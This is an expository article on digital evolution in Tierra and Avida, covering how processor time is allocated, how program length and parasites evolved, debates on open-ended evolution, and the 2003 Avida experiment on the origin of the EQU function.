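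The same program can therefore be nearly six times as fit as the ancestor or less than half as fit, depending on the slicer.

The 5.75 is the product of two advantages. The small organism uses 6.6 cycles per instruction copied, against the ancestor's 10.5, which makes it 1.6 times as efficient. The other factor, 3.6, is the ratio of the two lengths, and it comes from memory. An ancestor and its unfinished copy take up 160 cells, which is enough room for 3.6 of the small organisms with their copies. If every organism gets an equal slice, the small organisms in that space together receive 3.6 times as many cycles as the ancestor.

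Memory and processor time are separate resources, but giving every organism an equal slice lets a type gain processor time by using less memory. A soup that holds 375 ancestors would hold about 1,360 of the small organisms, each receiving a slice. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) reported a run of a billion cycles in which the population grew as the average length fell. If slices are instead proportional to length, each cell of memory brings in the same number of cycles whichever organism occupies it, and only the 1.6-fold advantage remains.

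Ray tested selection for small size by switching off mutation and starting a soup with one organism of 79 instructions and one of another length. When the other length was 80 or 81, neither type died out. From 82 upwards their numbers fluctuated chaotically, but up to 89 neither seemed to have an advantage. At 90 the shorter type was visibly ahead, and at 93 the longer one died out after about 6 million cycles. Small differences in length therefore had little effect, at least over these runs. The exception was an organism of length 89 that died out in under a million cycles because it needed about 40 per cent more cycles than normal to copy itself.

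### How far programs shrink

When the slicer favoured small size, programs shrank quickly. At the highest mutation rate that communities reliably survived, Ray's organisms shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30 in as little as 300 million cycles. In each run, they then stayed at one length however long the run continued. That length varied between runs that differed only in their random numbers, with some ending at 22, 27 or 30 instructions.

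Ray first concluded that evolution had got stuck. A run that has settled on a good 30-instruction design may be at a local optimum, where every small change makes the program worse, so it has no path to the 22-instruction design.

His 1995 report offered another explanation, based on four runs in the original instruction set and eight in each of three newer versions. The sets differed only subtly, mostly in how a program moves numbers between registers, but the results differed a good deal. On average, programs shrank to 35 per cent of their starting length in the original set, and to 60, 48 and 34 per cent in the second, third and fourth. Length declined smoothly in the second and third sets, but in the fourth it stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Ray could not tell which features of the instruction sets were responsible, because he had not varied them one at a time.

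In the fourth set, he compared the smallest organism from each of the eight runs. The cycles per copy below are the length multiplied by the cycles per instruction:

| Length | Cycles per instruction copied | Cycles per copy | Instructions copied per pass of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 688 | 1 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 143 | 3 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 122 | 3 |
| 26 | 3.73 | 97 | 2 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 95 | 2 |
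| 23 | 4.96 | 114 | 1 |
| 23 | 5.04 | 116 | 1 |
| 23 | 5.09 | 117 | 1 |
| 26 | 5.19 | 135 | 1 |

With one exception, the longer organisms use fewer cycles per instruction. The reason is in the last column. A loop that copies one instruction per pass has to test the count and jump back to the top for every instruction. Repeating the working steps two or three times before the test and jump, a technique called unrolling the loop, spreads this overhead over more instructions. The program gets longer but takes fewer cycles to copy each instruction. Ray therefore suggested that the longer designs had not got stuck on a poor solution.

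Ray's figures support this only in part. With equal slices, the organism that needs the fewest cycles to copy all of itself reproduces fastest, and on that measure the 43-instruction organism is the worst of the eight. The one with 24 instructions copies itself 1.5 times as fast. The 43-instruction organism would reproduce faster than that one only if slices grew with length to a power above about 0.7. Ray says that these runs favoured small size, so unless the power was close to 1, the run that produced the 43-instruction organism had probably got stuck. The fastest designs aren't quite the shortest. They have 24 and 26 instructions, and both unroll the loop once.

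### Reserving memory to collect cycles

The most elaborate unrolled loop belongs to an organism that Ray examined from the end of a 15-billion-cycle run in the original language. It has 36 instructions, fewer than half as many as the ancestor. Its loop copies three instructions per pass in 18 cycles, or six cycles per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

The repeated steps come in a different order each time, so the loop did not grow by copying a finished block of code. Ray wrote that no human programmer would have arranged the code this way, "unless perhaps very intoxicated". He also found it hard to imagine how random bit flips had produced a loop that needed every part in place to work.

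The organism also had a way of getting more processor time. In this run, an organism's time slice was one cycle for each memory cell it occupied. After measuring its 36 instructions, the organism doubled the figure and reserved 72 cells for its copy. The copy therefore had 36 working instructions, 36 unused cells, and a slice of 72 cycles instead of 36.

The copying loop uses the measured length to count how many instructions remain, so the doubling made the count start at 72 when there were only 36 instructions to copy. The loop had evolved to compensate by reducing the count by two for every instruction copied, which lengthened each pass from 15 cycles to 18.

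Expressed in slices, the bargain is a good one. The loop needs 12 passes to copy 36 instructions.

| Organism | Cycles spent in the loop | Slice | Slices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | about 800 | 80 | 10 |
| 36 instructions, reserving 36 cells | 180 | 36 | 5 |
| 36 instructions, reserving 72 cells | 216 | 72 | 3 |

The size-neutral rule is neutral only between organisms that fill the memory they reserve. Reserving a cell takes almost no processor time, while filling it takes several cycles, so an organism can gain by reserving cells and leaving them empty, since they still earn it processor time. Other organisms also bear much of the burden, because when the soup is full, the reaper makes room for the extra 36 cells by killing whichever organism is at the top of its queue.

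The same problem turned up in MacTierra, a later version of Tierra for the Macintosh. Its manual page, *Soup settings*, describes large organisms that collect plenty of processor time under the size-neutral rule but use only a small part of their space. MacTierra therefore offers an option that adjusts each organism's time slice by the proportion of its code that it uses to reproduce.

### Sudden changes of size

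If time slices grow faster than program length, programs evolve to be longer. In most of Ray's runs with this setting, length rose by small steps until it levelled off in the upper hundreds, but in one run it passed 23,000 instructions. An organism of that length and its copy take up more than three quarters of a 60,000-cell soup, leaving room for only one such pair.

Ray studied the size-neutral setting most thoroughly, in runs of up to 2.86 billion cycles. Organisms with about 80 instructions dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion cycles, depending on the run. Then organisms of 400 to 800 instructions took over within one or two million cycles. At the sample log's rate of about 2.5 generations per million cycles, the small organisms had lasted for hundreds or thousands of generations, and the change took about five at most. A long series of small steps could hardly spread that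 fast. A more likely cause is that parents measured themselves wrongly and produced offspring of very different lengths from their own.

Among the large organisms, one or two lengths would dominate for a long time, and then the soup would enter a period in which none did. In the most chaotic of these periods, no organism produced offspring even of its own length. Eventually organisms of one or two lengths that copied themselves faithfully took over again.

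Ray compared this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. The pattern is similar, but the cause may differ, because Eldredge and Gould attributed the bursts to new species forming in small, isolated populations, and Tierra's organisms all share one soup.

Ray (1991) reports in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that two communities died out soon after the dominant program length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400. He suspected that the programs had become too long to copy accurately at the mutation rate he had set.

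In size-neutral runs by Russell Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, length rose rapidly until a single organism filled more than half the soup, which left no room for a copy and ended the run. Ray's 400-to-800 plateau may therefore depend on details of his set-up. The version of Tierra used in *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009) prevents organisms from growing this large by rejecting any request for more than about a tenth of the soup.

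In a size-neutral run of 6 billion cycles reported in Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity showed no increase. Standish measured complexity roughly as the number of instructions that cannot change without altering how an organism interacts with others. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70. One organism of 397 instructions had a complexity of about 34, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour.

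Standish then tested settings between the two extremes. He knew that programs shrank at powers below 0.9, so he ran Tierra for 10 billion cycles at each step from 0.9 to 1. Complexity rose above the ancestor's most clearly at powers of 0.95 to 0.96, where length carries a small penalty. In the best run, at 0.96, an organism nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million cycles. Another organism more complex than the ancestor appeared after 4.1 billion cycles, and only simple ones appeared after that. Standish called this a small pilot study and did not test whether the differences between settings were statistically significant.

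## How did parasites arise in Tierra, and what followed them?

The quickest way for a Tierran program to become shorter was to lose its copying code and run a neighbour's instead. These parasites usually appeared within the first few million cycles of a run, and other programs then evolved to exploit them. Ray followed one such sequence for about a billion cycles and worked out how most of its programs operated.

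### One flipped bit

The ancestor finds its end by searching forwards for the marker 1 1 1 0, which occupies instructions 75 to 78, counting from 0. The search first passes the marker 1 1 0 0 at instructions 40 to 43, where the copying routine begins. The two markers differ only in their third digit, which is instruction 42 in the routine's marker. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of that instruction, the routine's marker also becomes 1 1 1 0, and the search stops there. The organism then calculates its length as 45, reserves 45 cells and copies only its first 45 instructions into them.

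Ray labelled the offspring 45aaa. The number in a label is the length, and the letters show the order in which types of that length appeared, so the ancestor is 80aaa. 45aaa can measure itself, reserve memory and divide, but it has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone in the soup. When it calls a copying routine, Tierra searches the surrounding memory, including memory that belongs to other organisms, for the marker 1 1 0 0. If an ancestor lies within the search limit, 45aaa's instruction pointer jumps into the ancestor's copying routine and executes it.

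The host's copy routine copies whatever the registers point to. One register holds the address to read from, another the address to write to, and another the number of instructions left to copy. When the parasite's instruction pointer enters the routine, these registers hold the parasite's values, so the host's code copies the parasite. Tierra permits this because the parasite's processor writes only to the memory block the parasite has reserved. At the end of the routine, the pointer returns to the parasite, which divides and starts again. The host loses no code or processor time, but the new parasites compete with its offspring for memory and turns.

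The parasite 45aaa takes 489 cycles to make its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor by the same method. If all time slices are equal, the parasite can therefore make 1.7 copies for each one its host makes.

An 80-instruction program has 400 bits, and at Tierra's usual rate of copying errors, this particular bit should flip in between one copy in 5,000 and one in 12,500. The sample run described earlier had some 900 births per million cycles, and background mutation roughly doubles the chances. By this rough calculation, the flip should occur once every three to five million cycles, which agrees with Ray's observation.

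### Resistance, capture and cheating

The earlier part of Ray's story was an arms race between parasites and hosts. The later part fits what ecologists call succession, in which one dominant type prepares the conditions for the next, as when the first plants on bare ground build up soil for larger ones.

Organisms with 79 instructions dominated some of Ray's soups for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these hosts, 79aab, by putting a single parasite, 45aaa, into a soup between two 79aab organisms. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. When he put 45aaa with the ancestor instead, the two settled into a stable cycle and coexisted indefinitely. Ray did not report which change in the code made 79aab resistant.

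Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions, 51aao, invaded successfully. It descends directly from 45aaa, with seven new instructions replacing one old one, and it could coexist with 79aab in a stable cycle. Fourteen other parasites of the same length could not invade. Ray didn't know where the seven instructions came from, but he had noticed that some parasites copied imprecisely and moved pieces of code from one organism to another, probably because they did not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. This shuffling kept evolution going even when he switched mutation off.

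The next important type was a host that gained from being parasitised. 80gai differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two of its changes turn it into a hyperparasite:

- Its copying routine does not return the pointer to the caller. It jumps straight to 80gai's own reproduction loop.
- It measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor does so only once.

When a parasite calls this routine, the pointer ends up in 80gai's code, which loads 80gai's location and length into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 80gai. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes the ordinary parasite's use of a host's code as informational parasitism, and the hyperparasite's capture of processors as energy parasitism.

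Measuring itself again would take the ancestor 26 extra cycles per copy, about 3 per cent. This is a small waste for an organism on its own, but when parasites are common, it lets the organism capture their processors. The hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup, so most organisms now had close relatives as neighbours.

Under these conditions, organisms evolved that could reproduce only in groups. One of them, 61acg, has to jump back to its measuring code after each copy, like the other hyperparasites, but the marker it jumps to is at the end of its code instead of the beginning. It can therefore reproduce only if a similar organism lies just before it in memory. The jump then lands in that neighbour's tail, and the pointer runs off the end of the neighbour, without executing anything important on the way, and enters 61acg from the top.

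Ray suggested that the social organisms' advantage was a shorter program. They were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their markers had three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight different markers, and using a neighbour's tail made it easier to manage with so few.

He also argued that the close relationship between neighbours had favoured social behaviour, as it often does in animals. Relatedness helps to explain why an animal would sacrifice something to help another. Here the neighbour sacrifices nothing, because the pointer passes through its tail on the other organism's processor time. Uniformity may have mattered for the simpler reason that an organism surrounded by its own kind will usually have the right marker beside it.

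Social organisms were vulnerable where the instruction pointer passed from one to the next. 27aab, a program of only 27 instructions, occupied the gap between two social organisms. It caught the pointer, loaded its own location and length into the registers, and passed the pointer to the social organism below, at a point after the code that would have corrected the registers. The social organism's processor then copied 27aab. Ray called such programs hyper-hyper-parasites.

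### Experiments with mutation switched off

Ray saved the types that evolved and could put any of them into a fresh soup. When he turned mutation off and allowed only exact copies, no new types appeared, so he could watch the numbers of existing types change.

In a soup of ancestors and 45aaa, the parasites multiplied while hosts were plentiful. As hosts became scarce, more and more parasites had none within the search limit. Their calls failed, and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again. Ray compared this to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. With H hosts and P parasites, they are:

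**rate of change of H = aH − bHP**

**rate of change of P = cHP − dP**

Hosts multiply at rate a on their own and decline in proportion to how often they meet parasites. Parasites grow only through these meetings, at a rate of cH per parasite, where H is the number of hosts. They die at rate d, so their numbers fall whenever H is below d/c. In Tierra, this threshold comes from the limit on how far a parasite can search for a host. A search of 200 to 400 instructions in each direction covers 400 to 800 cells, so in a soup of 60,000 cells many parasites will be out of reach of a host once there are fewer than about 75 to 150 hosts, compared with 375 in a full soup of ancestors.

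In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish later reported what may be another effect of this shortage. He examined three sets of between 69,000 and 199,000 types, each from a run of about a billion cycles, looking at mutations that made no difference to an organism's behaviour. These should be common among successful offspring, since most other mutations do harm, but they were rarer than the code allowed. He suggested that parasites multiply until there are too few hosts, so a new variant no better than the rest often has no host nearby and dies out.

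He tested the idea in a different model with 100 places, in which parasites reproduced twice as fast as hosts but only when next to a host. Harmless mutations were again too rare among the parasites. This supports his explanation, although a Tierra run without parasites would have been a more direct test.

Without parasites, hosts tended to crowd one another out. In the contests described earlier, types of nearly equal length coexisted, but the organism of 79 instructions eliminated the one of 93. When Ray put hosts of twenty sizes into one soup, only the eight smallest remained after 30 million cycles.

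Ray ran the same community again with the parasite 45aaa added. This time fifteen host types survived instead of eight, along with the parasite. He compared 45aaa to a keystone species, whose presence keeps strong competitors from eliminating other species.

It is less clear how the parasite did this. It can run any host's copying routine and does none of them direct harm, so it has no obvious way to hold back the small, successful hosts more than the rest. It may only have slowed the competition down. Parasites use up processor time, so hosts reproduce less often and take longer to replace one another. In that case, some of the fifteen would have died out later. Ray reported one run with the parasite and one without, which is too few to tell.

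Organisms could also help each other reproduce. Ray made two incomplete programs from the ancestor by hand, of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they both did, and they formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved by itself.

### How repeatable the story is

The first step happens easily. Standish's list from a 6-billion-cycle run includes an organism of exactly 45 instructions by 2 million cycles. Ray collected more than 29,000 self-copying types over several days of running Tierra, and 191 of them had 45 instructions.

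The later steps look rarer, which suggests that the full series from parasite to cheat was uncommon. Ray's collection included only two types with 51 instructions and one with 61. Its shortest type had 34, so none was as small as 27aab. These figures are limited evidence, because length is an imperfect guide to how a program behaves, and some of the types came from runs that produced very large organisms, where such small ones would be less likely.

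The outcome also depended on how Tierra allocated processor time and how often programs mutated. With equal time slices, the parasite 45aaa copies itself 1.7 times as fast as its host, the ancestor. If slices are proportional to length, this advantage disappears, because the parasite needs 10.9 cycles per instruction of its own length to make its first copy and the ancestor needs 10.5. Ray saw small parasites proliferate when he favoured small size, and he explored the ecology of only those communities in detail. The greatest variety of coexisting sizes occurred at one mutation every eight or 16 generations, and programs shrank fastest at one every four.

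Tim Taylor, an artificial life researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Creativity in Evolution* that parasites appeared mostly because particular features of Tierra and of Ray's ancestor made them very easy to evolve. The details of the first parasite, 45aaa, support this. Tierra lets organisms run each other's code, its jumps automatically search a neighbour's memory, and Ray happened to give the copying routine a marker one bit away from the end marker. If the two markers had differed by more bits, producing 45aaa would have taken more than one bit flip.

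Ray had not planned for parasites, but he recognised that the instruction set and operating system would determine which interactions were possible, so he and Taylor agree on a good deal. Ray's surprise does not show that parasites were unlikely under Tierra's rules, and a claim that they would arise in almost any such world needs evidence from other systems.

In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam observed that publications on systems like Tierra usually mentioned in passing that their results were typical, but rarely gave details. They knew of no systematic study of how much runs differed by chance, so they ran their own system, Cosmos, 19 times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. The runs behaved alike in general, but small differences accumulated until some outcomes were significantly different. They advised making at least nine runs before trusting a result.

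Programs in Cosmos cannot read each other's code, and no parasites like Tierra's appeared there. The study therefore provides no evidence about how often Ray's hyperparasites or cheats would return if he repeated his runs, but it is a good reason not to treat his one series as typical.

### Did new things keep appearing?

In 1991 Ray described his communities as showing open-ended evolution. He reasoned that organisms are part of one another's environment, so each new adaptation changes the problems the others face, and evolution could sustain itself. By 1996 he was more cautious. *Resulting Evolutions* (Ray, 1996) divided everything Tierra had produced into ecological solutions, such as parasitism, and optimisations, such as unrolled loops. Elsewhere, Ray (1996) estimated that digital evolution had increased complexity by a factor of two or three at most, compared with many orders of magnitude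 in nature.

Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but ultimately "peter out". His 6-billion-cycle run allows a closer look. He sorted its organisms by how they interacted with one another and found 26 distinct kinds, each with a date of first appearance and an estimate of complexity. Grouping them by date gives this picture:

| Cycles since the start | New kinds of organism | Average complexity, in instructions |
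|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 million | 8 | 54 |
| 100 to 500 million | 9 | 46 |
| 500 million to 2.4 billion | 0 | – |
| 2.4 to 5.2 billion | 9 | 37 |
| 5.2 to 6 billion | 0 | – |

About two thirds of the new kinds appeared in the first twelfth of the run. This fits Standish's remark in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* that Tierra produces most of its diversity very early. After a gap of about two billion cycles, nine more kinds appeared, all much simpler than the ancestor, which scored 70. A researcher who stopped the run at 2 billion cycles would have concluded that evolution had ended. These figures come from a single size-neutral run, so other settings might give a different pattern.

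Taylor accepted that new and successful programs kept appearing in systems of this type, though he doubted that they would do so forever. He objected that they were "more-of-the-same", such as slightly better copying code. In nature, organisms have acquired new senses, evolved flight, and joined into many-celled bodies. Tierra's organisms can only run code, copy it, and search for markers, and Taylor thought this restricted even the range of their ecological tricks. *Computational Life* (2024) similarly calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

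Tierra kept producing new programs, but new ways of interacting came in bursts, and whole new kinds of ability hardly appeared at all. Turnover alone is a poor guide to novelty, because a world can have a lifelike pattern of extinctions and still produce nothing fundamentally new. In *Models of Extinction*, Newman and Palmer describe Adami's long Tierra runs, in which the lifetimes of types roughly followed a power law, with very many short-lived types and a few that lasted a long time. Groups in the fossil record show a similar distribution.

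Mark Bedau and his colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give every type a counter that rises by one for each time step it survives, on the assumption that useful types last longer. To separate usefulness from luck, they build a "neutral shadow" of the system, with births and deaths at the same moments but with parents chosen at random. They then put a system into one of three classes:

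- **No adaptive activity:** no new types last long enough to count as useful.
- **Bounded activity:** useful new types keep appearing, but the number of types present at once stops growing.
- **Unbounded activity:** useful new types keep appearing and the number of types keeps growing.

Bedau and colleagues classified the fossil record as unbounded and Echo, an artificial ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland, as bounded. They did not classify Tierra in this study, but it would probably be bounded too, because its fixed memory limits how many types can exist at once. By this test, no soup of fixed size could count as unbounded forever, however novel its organisms were.

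*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reported that no artificial life system had yet appeared to reach the unbounded class. Alastair Channon's system Geb later did, and in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* he describes it as the first to pass the test. To deal with the problem of fixed size, he enlarges the world and the organisms' maximum number of neurons, then checks whether the most complex individuals become more complex. This method doesn't require complexity to grow forever in one small world.

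Standish investigated several possible causes of Tierra's stall, including its random numbers. Computers normally generate these by a fixed procedure, which cannot create information, so the complexity of the whole system has a limit. Standish replaced the procedure with a source that draws on unpredictable events in the computer's hardware. The most complex organism came from a run with the new source, but he thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant. The limit also seems too high to explain the stall, because it applies to the information in the entire simulator, which is far more than in an organism of about 100 instructions.

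He also suggested that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. Individual organisms became only slightly more complex during the first two billion years of life on Earth, and over the past 540 million years complexity has grown most clearly in ecosystems. Tierra's complexity might therefore lie in the relations between its organisms. He had no good way to measure this kind of complexity, so the suggestion remains untested.

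Ray and Standish both put much of the blame on Tierra's environment, which was too simple to keep presenting new problems. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray argued that great increases in complexity require a community of organisms that evolve in response to one another. He wanted a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. A mid-1990s magazine article from the California Academy of Sciences reported his estimate that a single machine with a complex enough environment would cost $300 million. He planned instead to spread Tierra over a network of computers whose owners would lend their spare capacity. According to Standish, the team kept many-celled organisms from reverting to single cells under mutation, but the organisms did not become more complex.

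## How does Avida pay its organisms in processor time?

Tierra's organisms could only copy themselves and exploit one another. When Chris Adami began working with Tierra in 1992, he also wanted them to solve mathematical problems, by any method. According to Ofria and Wilke, he monitored the numbers that each organism read and wrote. If an output was the sum of two inputs, the organism received extra cycles, and it could use any left over after computing the sum to copy itself. Some simple computations evolved, and Avida grew out of the same idea.

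### One organism to a cell

Avida's world is made of cells, usually arranged in a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each cell holds at most one organism, which has its own virtual processor and memory. Organisms normally cannot read or write each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise unless the experimenter changes the settings.

At birth, an organism's memory is just long enough to hold its program. To reproduce, the organism must extend its memory, copy its program into the new part one instruction at a time, and divide. Avida then resets the parent to its state at birth, so each later copy takes as much processor time as the first.

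The newborn goes into one of the eight neighbouring cells or into the parent's own, and any organism already there dies, so Avida needs no reaper. The experimenter can have newborns replace a neighbour at random or always replace the oldest organism, which is the parent 40 per cent of the time.

An Avida grid of 60 by 60 cells holds 3,600 organisms no matter how long their programs are, so a population cannot grow by evolving shorter programs the way Tierra's populations did.

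### Merit, gestation time and fitness

Merit, the number that fixes each organism's share of cycles, has no units and matters only by comparison. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. The supply stays at an average of 30 cycles per organism in each unit of time, which Avida's makers call an update:

**cycles per update = 30 × merit ÷ average merit of the population**

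If all organisms have the same merit and one doubles its own, that organism receives almost 60 cycles per update instead of 30. Once half the population has the doubled merit, those organisms receive 40 cycles each and the others 20. Once all of them have it, each receives 30 again.

Gestation time is the number of cycles an organism uses from birth to division, which makes it Avida's name for the copy cost. Fitness follows from the two numbers:

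**fitness = merit ÷ gestation time**

Avida-ED, a version for teaching, calls the same quantities "energy acquisition rate" and "offspring cost".

An organism with a merit of 100 and a gestation time of 400 cycles has a fitness of 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. If a mutation enables it to perform a computation that doubles its merit and takes 20 extra cycles, its fitness becomes 200 ÷ 420, or about 0.48. The computation would raise fitness as long as it took fewer than 400 extra cycles, the point at which fitness would be back to 0.25. In general, a computation raises fitness if it multiplies merit by more than it multiplies gestation time.

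Avida sets an organism's merit at the start of each gestation and holds it constant until division, when parent and offspring both receive a new merit based on what the parent has just computed. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this delay. Organisms that started life with a low merit might never get enough cycles to perform any computation. And if the reward were immediate, mutants that computed but never divided could take nearly all the processor time. Because of the delay, a newborn that has lost a computation through a copying error still runs at its parent's speed until it first divides.

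Most experiments also give longer programs more processor time, so that they are not at a disadvantage because they have more to copy. Tierra's size-neutral setting does the same, but some organisms exploited it by reserving memory they never filled. Avida makes this harder by discarding any reserved memory beyond the last instruction copied. It also blocks a division if the organism has filled less than half of its offspring's memory or executed less than half of its own program.

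### Nine computations

In Avida's standard environment, organisms can raise their merit by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. Each operation applies to one bit position at a time, and the answer must be right in all 32. The table gives the answer for one position, where A and B are the input bits. The last column gives the factor by which each operation multiplies the organism's merit.

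| Task | The answer is 1 if | Fewest NAND steps needed | Shortest known program | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 19 | 16 |
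| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are equal | 5 | 19 | 32 |

Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one of them, *nand*, performs logic. An organism has to build the other operations by feeding the results of one *nand* into another, while other instructions read, store and write the numbers. The reward for an operation is 2^n, where n is the minimum number of *nand* steps it needs. The reward is only a rough measure of difficulty. In the blog The Austringer's list of the shortest known hand-written program for each task, NOR takes as many instructions as EQU but earns half as much.

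Rewards multiply together, and each task counts only once per gestation. Avida checks only the output, so any method that gives the right answer earns the reward.

### The 2003 experiment

Darwin proposed that complicated organs such as the eye evolved through intermediate stages that were useful in themselves, sometimes for other purposes. Fossils rarely preserve all the stages, but an experimenter using Avida can save every one. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used this complete record to study how EQU evolved.

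Each population started with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but perform none of the nine tasks. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. On average, a copy of it contained 0.225 mutations. Each population ran for 100,000 updates, or about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

| Tasks that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
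|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler tasks | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines ten populations from each of 36 environments, which cover every way of leaving one or two of the eight simpler tasks unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in all 36, so no single task or pair of tasks was indispensable. Lenski and colleagues describe 34 per cent as only slightly lower than 46, and the difference is just short of statistical significance. It may still be real, since rewarding fewer steps should make EQU harder to evolve.

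In the bottom row, EQU earned the same reward, but simpler tasks earned none. These populations failed to evolve EQU even though each tested about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million where every task was rewarded. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

All 23 populations that evolved EQU performed simpler tasks first. The parents of the first EQU organisms could do between four and eight of these tasks, with a median of seven, but each simpler task was missing from at least one parent. The number of generations with mutations leading to EQU ranged from 51 to 721.

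### What breaks, and which steps did harm

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. The organism that first performed it had 60 instructions. To find out which ones EQU needed, the researchers replaced each in turn with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases, the organism could no longer perform EQU.

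A single mutation produced EQU by completing a structure that was mostly in place already. Of the 35 instructions EQU needed, 22 were also necessary for simpler tasks. Eight came from the ancestor, and all but one of the other 27 had arisen in earlier generations. Across all 23 populations, EQU needed between 17 and 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The shortest known program for EQU has 19 instructions. The count of 17 is lower because that organism had some redundant instructions, which removing instructions one at a time cannot reveal.

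Of the 111 steps on the route to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but the one just before EQU reduced it by more than half. That mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever had the resulting program. One of them had an offspring with a further mutation, which produced EQU and destroyed AND. Based on the rewards alone, the first mutation halved merit and the second multiplied it by 8 (32 for gaining EQU, divided by 4 for losing AND), so together they quadrupled it.

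The harmful mutation might have been present only by chance when EQU appeared. Lenski and colleagues tested this by reversing the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, and the organism lost the function. In five of the 23 populations the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it.

*Evolution*, a journal commentary by the biologists Nick Barton and Willem Zuidema, found this less surprising than it may seem. Barton and Zuidema (2003) reason that a mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s lasts for about 1/s generations, and that the helpful second mutation has to occur within that time. If the mutations occur at rates μ₁ and μ₂, then:

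**rate at which the pair arises ≈ μ₁ × μ₂ ÷ s**

In the 2003 experiment, an instruction had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing into any particular other instruction each time it was copied. If the first change halves fitness, the formula gives one occurrence of a given pair of changes in 50 million births, or about 14,000 generations of 3,600 organisms, which is nearly a whole run. But a program of 50 instructions has several hundred thousand possible pairs, so a population can produce many of them over a run. Barton and Zuidema note that most real organisms mutate too rarely for this, although they mention cases in RNA where a second change repairs the damage done by the first.

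A later study, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), tested whether harmful mutations matter for adaptation in general. It compared digital organisms that evolved normally with populations in which the researchers disallowed harmful mutations. The normal populations evolved higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the other populations could not reach.

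### Did the experimenter's rewards do the work?

The control that rewarded only EQU gave the strongest result of the 2003 experiment, and critics have used it as evidence against the experiment. Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic* (2009) that Avida finds EQU because its designers put knowledge about the target into the rewards. They call the rewards for simpler tasks "stair step active information" and point out that performance falls without them. Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are better explained by a designer than by natural selection.

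Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex feature that could build on simpler useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin claimed that complex features evolve where the intermediate stages are useful, and the experiment compared a world where those stages were useful with one where they weren't.

The critics are right that the designers chose the intermediate steps. All nine tasks are built from the same *nand* instruction, and the rewards rise with the number of *nand* steps a task needs. But the rewards did not specify a program or a route. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a blog post replying to a later paper by Ewert, stresses that the 23 populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, none of which matched the programmers' own. The experiment therefore shows that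 selection can assemble a complicated function when useful steps exist, but not how often such steps exist in nature. Barton and Zuidema consider that the crucial question. Population genetics does not answer it either, because its models take the available variants and their fitness as given.

Another criticism concerns the size of the rewards. The nine rewards together multiply merit by 33,554,432. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) reports runs with the standard settings in which average fitness rose about 20 million-fold in 10,000 generations. It compares this with the bacterium *E. coli*, whose growth rate rose by about 75 per cent in 20,000 generations in the laboratory.

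Nelson and Sanford also varied the rewards. With no rewards, seven of the nine tasks appeared by chance in most of their 20 runs, but they stayed rare, and XOR and EQU never appeared. So mutation alone can produce the simpler tasks, and the rewards keep them in the population long enough for more complex ones to build on them.

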